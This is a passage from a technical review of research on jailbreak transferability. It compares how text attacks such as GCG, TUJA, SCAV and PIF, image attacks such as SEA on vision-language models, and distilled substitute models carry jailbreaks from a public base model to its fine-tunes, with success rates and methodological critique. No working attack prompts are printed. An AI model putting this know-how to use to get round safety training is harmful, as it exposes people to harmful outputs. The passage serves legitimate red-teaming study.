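| PIF | 0% | 0.0% | n/a | 54% |

On Llama-2-7b-chat, TUJA succeeded on 21 more requests out of 100 than GCG, but its TSR on the fine-tunes was almost the same. LSGM-LILA succeeded on 17 more than GCG but had a lower TSR. An attacker choosing a method by its success on the base would have picked Guiding-GCG or TUJA over SCAV without getting a higher TSR.

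A method may have a low conditional rate because it is a stronger attack that succeeds on harder requests, not because its prompts are generally more fragile. On those requests, some prompts may barely work on the base, so a small change in the weights restores the refusal. Comparing the methods only on requests where all of them succeeded would remove this effect, but the published averages don't allow that.

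GCG's high rank on this base also doesn't hold on MaliciousInstruct, where its conditional rate for Llama-2-7b-chat is 45%, about the same as TUJA's and well below Guiding-GCG's 58%. The results suggest only that greater success on the base doesn't reliably raise the share of prompts that transfer.

The pattern is clearer in the last column, where all six methods that use GCG's gradient search score between 42% and 46%, whatever objective they optimize. This includes Guiding-GCG, even though it was designed to remove constraints specific to the source model. The methods that produce ordinary sentences score higher, with PIF at 54%, AutoDAN at 63% and SCAV at 68%.

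This gap exists partly because AutoDAN and SCAV do best on weakly defended models, where many prompts would work anyway. But SCAV still beats GCG on the more resistant models, the three Llama bases and Gemma, with a combined conditional rate of 54% compared with 42%. The style of the prompt may therefore matter more for transfer than the goal of the search, at least after light fine-tuning.

### How fair are the adapted baselines?

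Tan and colleagues re-implemented all seven methods to compare them with their own attack. Researchers in this position have little reason to tune a rival method carefully, even if they act in good faith. One check is to compare each method's success on the base with the results in its original paper.

| Method | Model and requests | Own paper | Test bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUJA | Llama-2-13b-chat | 62% | 59% (AdvBench) |
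| SCAV | Llama-2-7b-chat, AdvBench | 44% to 60%, depending on the criterion | 52% |
| Guiding-GCG | Llama-2-7b-chat, HarmBench | 78% | 66% |
| Guiding-GCG | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HarmBench | 85% | 67% |
| PIF | Llama-2-7b-chat, MaliciousInstruct | 97% to 100% | 0% |

TUJA and SCAV perform close to their published results, which is especially reassuring for SCAV because Tan and colleagues list no settings for it.

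Guiding-GCG was probably weaker in the test bed than it could have been. Yang and colleagues optimized a 100-token prefix on 20 requests together and applied it to 200 others. In their tests, 100 tokens worked better than 20 or 50, and a prefix worked better than a suffix. Tan and colleagues report a suffix length of 20. In the original paper, a prefix optimized on Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded on 82% of requests to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model from another developer. In the test bed, Guiding-GCG ran on Qwen-7b-chat and succeeded only 22.4% of the time on that model's own fine-tunes, with the same list of requests and the same judge. The two Qwen models are from different generations, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

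The 20-token limit also applied to GCG, TUJA, IRIS and DSN, so comparisons among the five attacks with this limit are reasonably fair. Yang and colleagues found that GCG also improved with a longer prompt. Comparisons with AutoDAN and SCAV are less fair because they rewrite whole passages of text. Tan and colleagues also give just one layer setting each for IRIS (layer 10) and LSGM-LILA (layer 16), although the bases have between 28 and 40 layers. The best layer probably differs between models, and a poor choice could be one reason LSGM-LILA scored 8.0% on the Gemma fine-tunes.

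PIF has by far the largest discrepancy, partly because the two evaluations judged success differently. Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, while the test bed requires a substantial instance of the harmful behaviour. Under the looser rule, PAIR scored 56% on Llama-2-13b-chat in the PIF paper, compared with 2% in the test bed. When Lin and colleagues added GPT-4 as a second judge, PIF's success rate against GPT-4 dropped from 97.7% to 63.6%.

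The judge doesn't explain all of PIF's success, though. The answers PIF drew from Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5 on a separate harmfulness rating, depending on the source model. PIF normally tries a few versions on the target, which isn't allowed in the no-box setting, but it still reached 73% success on Llama-2-13b-chat with a single query. The choice of source model also made little difference. Lin and colleagues usually ran PIF on BERT-Large, a small older language model, and switching to Llama-2-7b-chat only reduced success on the 13b model from 100% to 97.7%.

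The examples printed in the PIF paper suggest another explanation for the zeros. They present the request as part of a dialogue in which the assistant has already begun to agree. This framing is itself a jailbreak technique, and the paper's pseudocode omits it. If Tan and colleagues followed the pseudocode, they tested the synonym swaps without the framing. They list no settings for PIF, so this is a guess, but the zeros are weak evidence about the method as its inventors ran it.

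The attack that Tan and colleagues built themselves reached a TSR of 69.6% on the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes, far above any of the seven, but it had two further advantages. They chose two of its settings by measuring its success on the Alpaca fine-tune of Llama-2-7b-chat, which is one of the forty targets in the main comparison. They also gave it information from four other fine-tunes of the same base, while the seven adapted methods had only the base, so its lead over them reflects both a better method and extra information. A fairer comparison would let every method use those four models, for instance to discard prompts that fail on them.

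### Do existing methods lack a way to use the base?

In the first version of their paper, Tan and colleagues wrote that existing approaches "lack mechanisms to leverage" a known base, which leads to substantially lower success rates. Taken literally, this is wrong. All seven methods read the base's gradients, hidden states or predictions at every step. The latest version makes a narrower claim, that such methods improve the attack on the source model and treat transfer as a by-product. That is accurate for these seven when run on a single base. None of them compares the base with a fine-tune or tries to predict which weaknesses further training will remove. (SEA, a method adapted from image attacks, does imitate fine-tuning by adding random noise to the base.)

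The second half of the original claim depends on the model family. SCAV reaches 71% to 76% on fine-tunes of DeepSeek and Baichuan2 without modelling fine-tuning, and about 83% of the prompts that work on those two bases also work on their fine-tunes, which doesn't leave much room for improvement. On fine-tunes of the three Llama bases, none of the seven exceeds 37% on AdvBench, so a method that anticipated the effects of fine-tuning could add much more.

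The base may also contribute little to high scores on weakly defended families. In tests by Xu and colleagues, SCAV prompts prepared on Llama-2-7b-chat drew useful answers from GPT-4 Turbo on 52% of AdvBench requests, compared with 44% from Llama-2-7b-chat itself. The rate on a second list, StrongREJECT, was 20%, so the advantage isn't general. Still, prompts that transfer this well between unrelated models might work on DeepSeek's fine-tunes when prepared on almost any model.

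The two sets of Guiding-GCG results on resistant models are roughly comparable, because both use HarmBench requests and the same judge. Prompts that Yang and colleagues prepared on Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded on 5.2% of requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 15.8% to Gemma-7b-it. With the matching base as the source, the weaker version of Guiding-GCG in the test bed scored 28.8% on the Llama-3 fine-tunes and 31.4% on the Gemma fine-tunes, even though these figures use TSR, the stricter measure.

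This suggests that using the right base helps most against well-defended models. However, the two experiments did not use identical targets, and fine-tuning may have made the test bed's models slightly easier to break. Running the seven methods on mismatched bases, as Tan and colleagues did for GCG, would show how much of their success comes from knowing the base.

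## Image attacks across fine-tuned vision-language models

The idea of attacking a fine-tune through its public base comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker makes small changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers later tried this on vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images. Tan and colleagues adapted three of the image methods to text.

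### Classifiers and their fine-tunes

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) prepared altered pictures on one classifier and tried them on its fine-tune, without any access to the fine-tune. They changed every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increased the first classifier's error:

x̂ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(y, f(x)))

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, ℓ is the loss of classifier f, and ε is the size of the change.

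In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took a small base network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, fine-tuned it on digits from another dataset, and attacked the result with adversarial images made using the base. The fine-tuned network's accuracy fell to 17.53%, while that of a network trained from scratch on the second dataset stayed above 80%. They also tested two networks fine-tuned from the same base. Images made using one lowered the other's accuracy only to 70.59%, so the attack transferred much better from a base to its fine-tune than between two fine-tunes.

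Tan and colleagues cite this paper as showing that a model's base is a better source of attacks than other models are. Its main experiment compared different targets rather than different sources, although the result points the same way. The fine-tuning used only 74 pictures, so the fine-tuned model may have been almost identical to its base.

When Zhang and colleagues attacked the fine-tunes in this study directly, the fine-tunes resisted better than networks trained from scratch, so they were not easier to fool in general. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that fine-tunes were easier to fool than networks trained from scratch on most of its datasets, so some of the weakness that other classifiers seem to inherit from a pretrained model may be general fragility. *Renofeation* (2020) found that attacks prepared on a pretrained model still worked on fine-tunes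 even when the training had updated every layer. Retrained models resisted these attacks, and the paper suggests this may be because they were less similar to the pretrained model.

In *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) designed an attack on the early layers of an image model, which fine-tuning changes least. These layers respond to simple features, such as edges and textures, that are useful for almost any task. The Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack (L4A) searches for a single pattern that strongly raises these layers' activity when added to a picture. This disturbs everything the later layers compute, whatever task the model was fine-tuned for. With random noise added during the search, L4A beat earlier methods by a large margin across ten tasks.

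*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) extended this approach to vision transformers, a newer type of image model, and to tasks such as finding objects in a picture. The attack calculates a separate pattern for each picture, which makes it stronger than an attack that uses one universal pattern.

### Image jailbreaks usually fail on other models

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into vectors, a small connector (or projector) converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. To jailbreak a VLM, an attacker can optimize an image's pixels until the model complies with harmful requests sent with the image.

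Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open VLMs in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their images always worked on the model they were optimized on but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Optimizing an image on eight models at once took about as many steps as optimizing it on one. The resulting image worked on all eight but still failed on models outside the group.

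The only successes were between models with a shared starting point. In one test, four VLMs began with the same encoder, language model and untrained connector. One was trained on a single dataset and the others on that dataset plus more. A picture optimized on the first raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself. (The score came from Claude 3 Opus, which rated how harmful and useful the answers were.)

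A second test more closely resembles the relationship between a public base and its fine-tune, because the target was a later version of the source. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image on a VLM after one epoch of training, then tried it on the same VLM after further training on the same data. The effect faded steadily, and by the third epoch the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% expected without an attack.

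Attack images sometimes failed to transfer even between models that started from identical parts. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Images optimized on a model trained jointly from the start had no effect on one whose connector was first trained alone. This suggests that transfer depends heavily on how the connector passes visual information to the language model.

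Schaeffer and colleagues then optimized images on groups of models closely related to the target. With eight models in the group, the attack was almost as successful as possible on every target except the one whose connector had been trained first. An attacker who knows the public base could create such a group by fine-tuning that base several times, although this would take a lot of computation.

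### Why the connector matters

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain these failures by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation of that input. Suppose a network computes an output from a representation φ(x):

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network can compute exactly the same function with a different internal representation:

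φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The matrix Q cancels out, so any change to the input x affects both networks' outputs equally. But if the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation, the output changes by w · δ in the first network and by w · (Qδ) in the second. The two changes are equal only if Q happens to preserve δ's effect on the output.

If Q is a random rotation, an attack optimized on the first network is as likely to push the second one the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times that on the first, where H is the number of dimensions, or just over 1% when H is 4,096. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't differ by random rotations, but the example shows how two models can behave alike and still respond differently to the same internal change.

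They argue that a picture affects a VLM's language model more like an internal change than like ordinary input. In their tests, no two VLMs represented the same pictures similarly just after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimized the vectors entering the language model directly, the attack did transfer. A real attacker can usually submit only a picture, so this result is evidence about why image attacks fail to transfer, not a practical attack.

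Text suffixes often transferred between the same kind of VLMs. Gupta and colleagues ran GCG on two models at a time and tested the suffixes on 14 others, where success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed somewhat stronger between models with the same language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

### How SEA imitates fine-tuning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (SEA) specifically for fine-tunes of a known VLM. SEA builds on the finding that groups of closely related models make good sources for attacks. It creates temporary related models by adding random noise to the base's weights, so the attacker doesn't have to train any.

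At each step of the search, SEA replaces the weights of the vision encoder and connector, θ₀, with a slightly different set:

θ = θ₀ + δ, where δ ~ N(0, (σ × std(θ₀))²)

SEA scales the noise δ to the spread of the weights in each layer, and σ sets its overall strength. At each step, SEA uses the noisy copy to calculate a small change to the pixels, applies it, and draws new noise. An image that works on hundreds of such copies should depend less on the exact weights of the base, and may therefore also work after real fine-tuning.

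The search first adjusts the picture to make the model more likely to produce toxic text in general, then to make it more likely to begin its answers with an affirmative phrase. The noise makes the second goal harder to reach. SEA therefore also instructs the model in the text of the request to begin with that phrase, so the attack relies less on the picture.

Wang and colleagues used two public bases, the two-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. They fine-tuned each in four ways on 3,927 examples designed to improve safety, then tested the picture on 520 AdvBench requests. The attacker had no contact with the fine-tuned models before the test. The table shows success rates for the larger model.

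| Attack | Public base | Language model trained | Language model and connector trained | Language model and vision encoder trained | All parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text instruction alone | 15.0% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary optimized picture | 98.8% | 43.1% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SEA | 99.7% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 86.5% |

The ordinary attack image kept nearly half its effect when the vision encoder stayed fixed, but none when fine-tuning changed the encoder. This is consistent with image attacks depending on how each model converts images into vectors. SEA worked in all four cases and did even better on the smaller model, reaching 96.4% after all parts were trained.

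SEA worked much better with both the text instruction and the noise used in optimizing the image. On the larger model with all parts trained for safety, its success rate fell from 86.5% to 17.7% without the instruction and to 1.9% without the noise. The instruction alone also scored 1.9%, so an image optimized without noise added nothing. After general training on 205,000 examples from another dataset, the full attack scored 91.2%, compared with 52.5% without the instruction and 26.4% without the noise.

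### What counts as success for SEA

The success rates for SEA probably overstate how much harmful content it produces. An answer counted as a success if it contained a chosen affirmative phrase and no words from a list of typical refusals. SEA instructs the model to use that phrase, so a model could pass by using it and then writing something useless. On the smaller base, the text instruction alone had a 90.4% success rate. The shared test bed uses a stricter judge, so its rates aren't comparable with these.

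The same rule may also understate the effect of the ordinary picture. When Wang and colleagues trained only the language model on the general dataset, the fine-tuned model failed to refuse 45.4% of harmful requests with no attack, compared with 0.4% for the base. They attribute most of the ordinary picture's apparent success on this model to the general loss of safety. But one version of the picture raised that failure rate to 91.0%, while scoring only 3.5% under the stricter rule. The picture clearly had some effect on the fine-tuned model, even if some of the extra answers were nonsense.

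SEA was also tested on the 50 AdvBench requests it was optimized on, because the test used the full list of 520. This overlap could have raised the success rate by at most about ten percentage points, far less than SEA's lead.

A separate test of toxicity gives better evidence that the picture itself transfers, because it left out the text instruction to use a particular phrase. Wang and colleagues gave the safety-trained model 1,225 passages to continue. The share of continuations that an automatic classifier marked as toxic in some way rose from 15.1% to 58.2% with the SEA picture, but fell to 8.2% with an ordinary optimized picture. A second classifier showed the same pattern. However, writing toxic text is different from giving useful help with a harmful request.

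SEA has only been shown to work on closely related models. Its images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same model family. Wang and colleagues also did not limit how much each pixel could change, so the images may look unnatural, and a service that screens for unusual images might catch them.

### Newer attacks may not need the base

Two papers from 2026 report image attacks that transfer much more widely. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* introduces UltraBreak, which transforms the image during the search and limits the kinds of patterns it can contain. It also targets an answer's meaning instead of its exact wording, a change similar to the one Guiding-GCG made for text. The paper reports strong transfer between models and attributes much of it to this looser goal.

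*Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* uses complex patterns meant to overload the model. On one benchmark, prompts optimized on InternVL3.5 succeeded against that model 83.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for prompts optimized on Qwen2-VL and 80.3% for those optimized on Llama 3.2-Vision. Optimizing on the target itself raised this attack's success rate by only 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, so knowing the target's base could hardly raise it more.

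The new results don't contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who tried different attacks and said that better methods might transfer. But they weaken the case that an attacker needs the public base to jailbreak a VLM with an image. The base would still matter if a company's safety training blocked the general attacks but not ones tailored to its model.

### Adapting image attacks to text

Tan and colleagues combined three image methods with GCG and ran them on the public bases in their test bed. The first two were L4A and SEA. The third, DI-GCG, adapts a method that randomly resizes and pads an image during the search, so the attack doesn't depend on each pixel's exact position. The table shows the average transfer success rate for AdvBench requests across five fine-tunes of each base.

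| Public base | DI-GCG | L4A | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 3.2% | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.4% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 7.4% | 2.8% | 14.2% |
| Deepseek-7b-chat | 10.4% | 8.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen-7b-chat | 11.8% | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7b-Instruct | 12.0% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 7.0% | 3.0% | 30.2% |
| Baichuan2-7b-Chat | 10.0% | 11.0% | 40.4% |

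DI-GCG and L4A did much worse than plain GCG on every base. SEA beat plain GCG on seven of the eight bases, all but Llama-2-7b, but its lead was less than two percentage points on three of them. On the HarmBench requests, SEA did better than plain GCG on four bases and worse on four. The noise may help a little, but much less than Wang and colleagues found for images.

Tan and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difference between slightly changing an image and changing a prompt. Small pixel changes can add up over hundreds of noisy copies of the model to a pattern that works on most of them. GCG has to swap whole tokens, and noise in the weights probably makes it even harder to predict which swaps will help. The noise can also lead the search to keep a token that happened to work well on one copy.

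An image can also vary in far more ways than a text suffix. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that a 20-token suffix can take about 10¹⁰⁰ forms, whereas a 512 by 512 pixel image can take about 10 to the power of two million. They suggest that this freedom lets an ordinary image attack fit the quirks of its source model. It may also explain why SEA succeeds, since some of those images are more likely to work on the base and all its noisy copies, while few 20-token suffixes may do so.

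L4A has a further problem in language models. It relies on early layers that fine-tuning barely changes, but when Tan and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b-chat with its five fine-tunes layer by layer, they found no layers that had clearly stayed the same. They therefore used middle layers that had changed somewhat less than others. L4A's goal also suits classifiers better than language models. Disturbing a classifier's early layers is enough to produce a wrong label, but a language model with disturbed layers may just write nonsense, which doesn't count as a jailbreak.

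The text versions also differ from the originals in ways that could have weakened them. DI-GCG replaces resizing with 20 paraphrases of the harmful request. Resizing barely changes a picture's content, but a paraphrase can change most of the tokens, so the suffix has to work in 20 quite different contexts. The text version of SEA adds noise only to the last layer of the language model, while the original changes the whole vision encoder and connector, through which the attack enters the model. Tan and colleagues mention no equivalent of SEA's text instruction, without which the original lost most of its success on safety-trained models. These adaptations worked poorly in their tests, but a closer adaptation of SEA might do better.

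An experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that the difficulty comes from searching over tokens, not from the fine-tunes. They attacked language models with soft prompts, vectors fed directly into the model in place of words, which an attacker can adjust as gradually as pixels. Soft prompts almost never transferred between independently developed models. But when Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several points, soft prompts transferred well among the resulting set of 13 models, which included the original, and many were as successful on the target as on the source.

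The fine-tuning was short, at most 800 steps, and the strength of the soft prompts varied a lot between runs. An attacker can't send soft prompts to a service that accepts only text. Still, the experiment shows that fine-tunes of one language model can share weaknesses that GCG's token search may miss.

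## Twenty models compared: representation similarity and transfer

A fine-tune starts as an exact copy of its base, and after light training the two models still process text in much the same way. Attacks may transfer between them because of this similarity, whatever its cause. If so, an unrelated model that processed text the same way would be equally useful to an attacker, who might even be able to train one. But descent from the base could also matter apart from this similarity, because a fine-tune inherits particular refusals and the gaps in them.

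In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) argue for the first explanation. They measured how similarly 20 open models represent ordinary prompts and compared this with how well jailbreaks transferred between them. They then made some of the models more alike and measured transfer again. The detailed figures below come from the June 2025 preprint, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

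### Two million answers

The sample contains seven Llama 3 models, seven Gemma models and six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. All are chat models with safety training, and three of them (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-7b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) are also public bases in the shared test bed. None is a third-party fine-tune of another model in the sample.

The prompts come from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. The strategies include role-play, appeals to authority, encoded text and ready-made GCG suffixes. Each model answered every prompt ten times, producing just over two million answers. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

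Angell and colleagues summarize the ten scores in two ways:

strength(x, M) = (1/10) × Σ score(x, rⱼ)

success(x, M) = the highest score(x, rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is model M's j-th answer to prompt x. If the model refuses nine times and then gives an answer that scores 0.9, the prompt's strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included scores of both 0 and 1, so an experiment that samples a single answer can easily miss a working jailbreak. In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) said that even ten answers are far too few, because a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance will appear on a heavily used service.

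### How to compare two models' representations

Two models' hidden states can't be compared number by number. The vectors may have different lengths, and the same information may lie along different directions. Angell and colleagues instead compare which prompts each model places close together, a method they took from earlier research on whether different models converge on the same representations:

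1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset.
2. Record each model's hidden state at the last token of each prompt, 80% of the way through its layers.
3. For every prompt, find the 100 other prompts with the closest hidden states, and draw a link to each.
4. Divide the number of links that both models share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

similarity(A, B) = |links in A ∩ links in B| / |links in A ∪ links in B|

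Suppose there are four prompts, asking for a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a poem and a song, and each prompt has one link. Model A links the two recipes to each other, and the poem and the song to each other. Model B does the same, except that it links the song to the cake recipe instead of the poem. The models share three links out of five different ones, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

Scores in the study can look low because two models that agree on half of every prompt's neighbours score only 0.33. Random neighbours would score about 0.005. Few pairs scored above 0.5, which corresponds to agreement on two thirds of the neighbours.

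The measure ignores rotation, so it would give a similarity of 1 for the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' example, which differ only in the rotation of their internal vectors. Ignoring rotation makes sense for text jailbreaks but would be misleading for attacks that change hidden states directly.

### Similarity and transfer

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target, using a standard measure called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target (with a score of at least 0.5) was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one. The study's 380 pairs count each direction separately, and the researchers averaged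 the two directions to get 190 distinct pairs.

A high AUROC means that an attacker can use prompts' strength on the source to choose which ones to send, but it doesn't mean that most prompts transfer. If 1,000 prompts worked on the source and only the ten strongest also worked on the target, the AUROC would be close to 1, while the conditional transfer rate would be 1%.

No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity therefore seems to have been sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer in this sample. Angell described the overall correlation as loose. Some strategies and requests probably work on almost any model, which would make the source model's ranking informative even when the two models have little in common.

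The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as evidence that it strengthens with scale. But only six models are that large, and they form 15 pairs. Three of those pairs are between successive 70B models from Meta and one is between two Qwen models, and these four could account for much of the trend.

Models from the same family were generally more similar, but they also tend to have the same developer, overlapping training data and related safety training, any of which could make the same jailbreaks work on them. The overall correlation therefore can't separate the effect of similarity from that of shared origin. The 133 cross-family pairs alone would provide a better test.

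A public base and a light fine-tune of it would probably be more similar than almost any pair of models in the study, so by this pattern jailbreaks should transfer well between them. Results from the test bed only partly support this, since about half of the GCG prompts that worked on Llama-2-7b-chat failed on its fine-tunes. Differences in strength might explain some of those failures, because a suffix that works on the base only once in ten tries could easily fail on a nearly identical fine-tune.

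### Same representations, different refusals

An audience member at the talk raised the more basic objection that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet the two versions would refuse very different things. Angell replied that using harmless prompts makes the test harder, so a correlation found this way is stronger evidence. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't answer the counterexample, and Angell accepted that one could construct such cases.

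The objection applies to a company that adds its own safety training to raw pretrained weights. Those weights could score as highly similar to the company's finished model but still be a poor source of attacks on it. None of the 20 models is a raw pretrained model, so the finding that attacks never transfer badly between highly similar models may not extend to this case.

### Personas and ciphers

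In a comparison added to the final version of the paper, Angell and colleagues found that persona-style prompts transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. A persona-style prompt puts the request in a story or gives it a respectable purpose, while a cipher-based prompt disguises the text, for instance by encoding it or removing the vowels. Their explanation is that prompts in natural language exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on one model's quirks.

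In the talk, Angell said that adversarial suffixes also transferred less well than the original GCG paper had suggested. This fits the test bed results, where attacks written in ordinary sentences had higher conditional transfer rates than the GCG variants. Angell suspects that the two kinds of attack work differently, with suffixes suppressing the model's internal signal for refusing and personas pitting its training to be helpful against its training to be harmless.

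A simpler explanation for ciphers is that a model has to decode the request before it can comply, and some models can't. In one of Angell's examples, a model misunderstood a request with the vowels removed and gave harmless general advice instead. If the source can read a cipher and the target can't, the attack will fail for reasons unrelated to safety. A base and its fine-tune usually have similar abilities, so ciphers might transfer better between them than they did across this sample.

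### Training a substitute on harmless answers

To get beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues changed the similarity of three pairs of models by distillation, treating the target as if it were a closed service. The procedure needs only the target's text:

1. Send the target 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions and collect its answers.
2. Give harmful AdvBench requests to the source and collect 5,120 of its own refusals.
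3. Fine-tune the source on both sets for one epoch.

The target never receives a harmful request. According to Angell, the fine-tuning data includes refusals because fine-tuning on the harmless answers alone destroyed the source's safety training.

| Target (teacher) | Source (student) | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | up by 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | up by 0.10 to 0.12 |
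| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B | from 0.28 to 0.42 |

The two models in the last pair had about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours in common before training and about 59 after. Most of the increase came early in the epoch.

Transfer also increased in all three pairs. The researchers measured it by selecting prompts above a certain strength on the source and averaging their success on the target. They did this with the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and again with new GCG suffixes, which they optimized on the source both before and after the training. Angell described the improvement with the new suffixes as marginal for the smallest models but as a relative gain of almost 50% or more for the larger ones. The largest pair also had the largest gain in similarity, and three pairs are too few to tell whether size or similarity made the difference.

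### What the distillation experiment establishes

The experiment shows that this training increased transfer, but it is weaker evidence that greater similarity was the reason. Training on the target's answers also teaches the source the target's style, including how it opens and formats a reply, and Guiding-GCG argues that differences in formatting can stop a suffix from transferring. Fine-tuning the source on a third model's answers would show how much of the gain depends on copying the target in particular. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because similarity rose early and levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that the curves differ because they measured similarity at only one layer.

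The prompt selection also complicates the result. Before training, one well-known role-play jailbreak worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama-3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it refused this jailbreak far more often. Prompts like this one then drop out of the set that counts as strong on the source model, which raises the set's average success.

Suppose 100 prompts work on the source and 40 of them also work on the target. If training makes the source refuse 30 of the prompts that fail on the target, the transfer rate rises from 40% to 57% (40 out of 70) with no new successes. The source has become better at screening out prompts that fail on the target, which is different from acquiring the target's weaknesses, as the preprint describes the result. Counting successful prompts before and after training would show how much of each occurred.

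Even so, an attacker can try the method when the base is unknown. It is a controlled version of what may have happened by accident with Vicuna, whose training on ChatGPT's outputs was one proposed reason for GCG's success against GPT-3.5. The distillation used 52,000 complete answers, whereas identifying the base with the provenance test by Nikolić and colleagues takes at most a few thousand one-token replies. Distillation might work with fewer answers, since the similarity levelled off early.

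The study didn't include a base and its fine-tune, so it is unclear how a distilled substitute would compare with the real base. An attacker who already has the base might gain little from distilling the fine-tune's answers into it. When Angell and colleagues distilled a larger Llama model into a smaller one, the models' similarity hardly changed, perhaps because they already had so much in common. The main results come from three model pairs, one training setup and one kind of optimized attack, so they show that a substitute can help but not how much it usually helps.

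### How much fine-tuning contributes to an answer

Similarity scores describe whole models, but *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measured how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a single prompt. It compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from, so "fine-tuning" here includes the safety training.

To calculate the tuning contribution (TuCo), Nuti and colleagues run the chat model and, at every layer, also calculate what the raw model's version of that layer would have added to the same hidden state:

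Pₗ = raw layer's output

Fₗ = chat layer's output − raw layer's output

TuCo = ‖Σ Fₗ‖ / (‖Σ Pₗ‖ + ‖Σ Fₗ‖)

The sums run over all layers at the prompt's last token, and the double bars denote a vector's size, measured as the sum of its entries' absolute values. If the pretraining part has size 80 and the fine-tuning part has size 20, TuCo is 0.2.

TuCo generally fell under three kinds of jailbreak: GCG strings, translation into languages with little text online, and many-shot prompts, which show the model a long series of harmful examples. On Llama-2-7b-chat, TuCo perfectly separated harmful requests with GCG strings from the same requests without them. On Llama-2-13b-chat, it was highest for English requests, followed by Japanese, Hungarian, and then Swahili and Malayalam, which matches how common these languages are on the web. Other models followed this order less closely. On Gemma 7B,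 for example, TuCo was usually lower for Japanese than for Swahili or Malayalam.

TuCo was also lower when a jailbreak succeeded. Its AUROC for predicting success was between 0.83 and 0.94 on four of the six models tested, 0.66 on Vicuna-13B, and no better than chance on Llama 3 8B, where hardly any attacks worked. The test mixed plain requests with requests that carried a GCG string, so TuCo may partly have detected the string rather than whether the jailbreak succeeded. The test counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success.

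Nuti and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning part by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 and found that this changed the models' answers to questions about knowledge, politics and religion. Raising it by 25% in Llama 2 13B, for example, increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The size of the fine-tuning part therefore affects behaviour, but they did not test whether it affects refusals. The link between TuCo and jailbreaks is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. A refusal is itself a product of fine-tuning, so TuCo may be low because the model is about to comply.

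If jailbreaks work by weakening the effect of safety training, this would help explain why they still work after a later fine-tune. The model would fall back on abilities from pretraining, which all its descendants share, and a light fine-tune on school mathematics would be unlikely to change either those abilities or the weakness in the safety training. An attacker could calculate TuCo on a public base whenever the developer has also released the raw model, but Nuti and colleagues didn't test transfer, so it is unclear whether low values would identify the prompts that transfer. The evidence is better for linear probes, which Tan and colleagues trained on the base's hidden states to predict transfer with about 75% accuracy.

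### An inherited circuit with new blind spots

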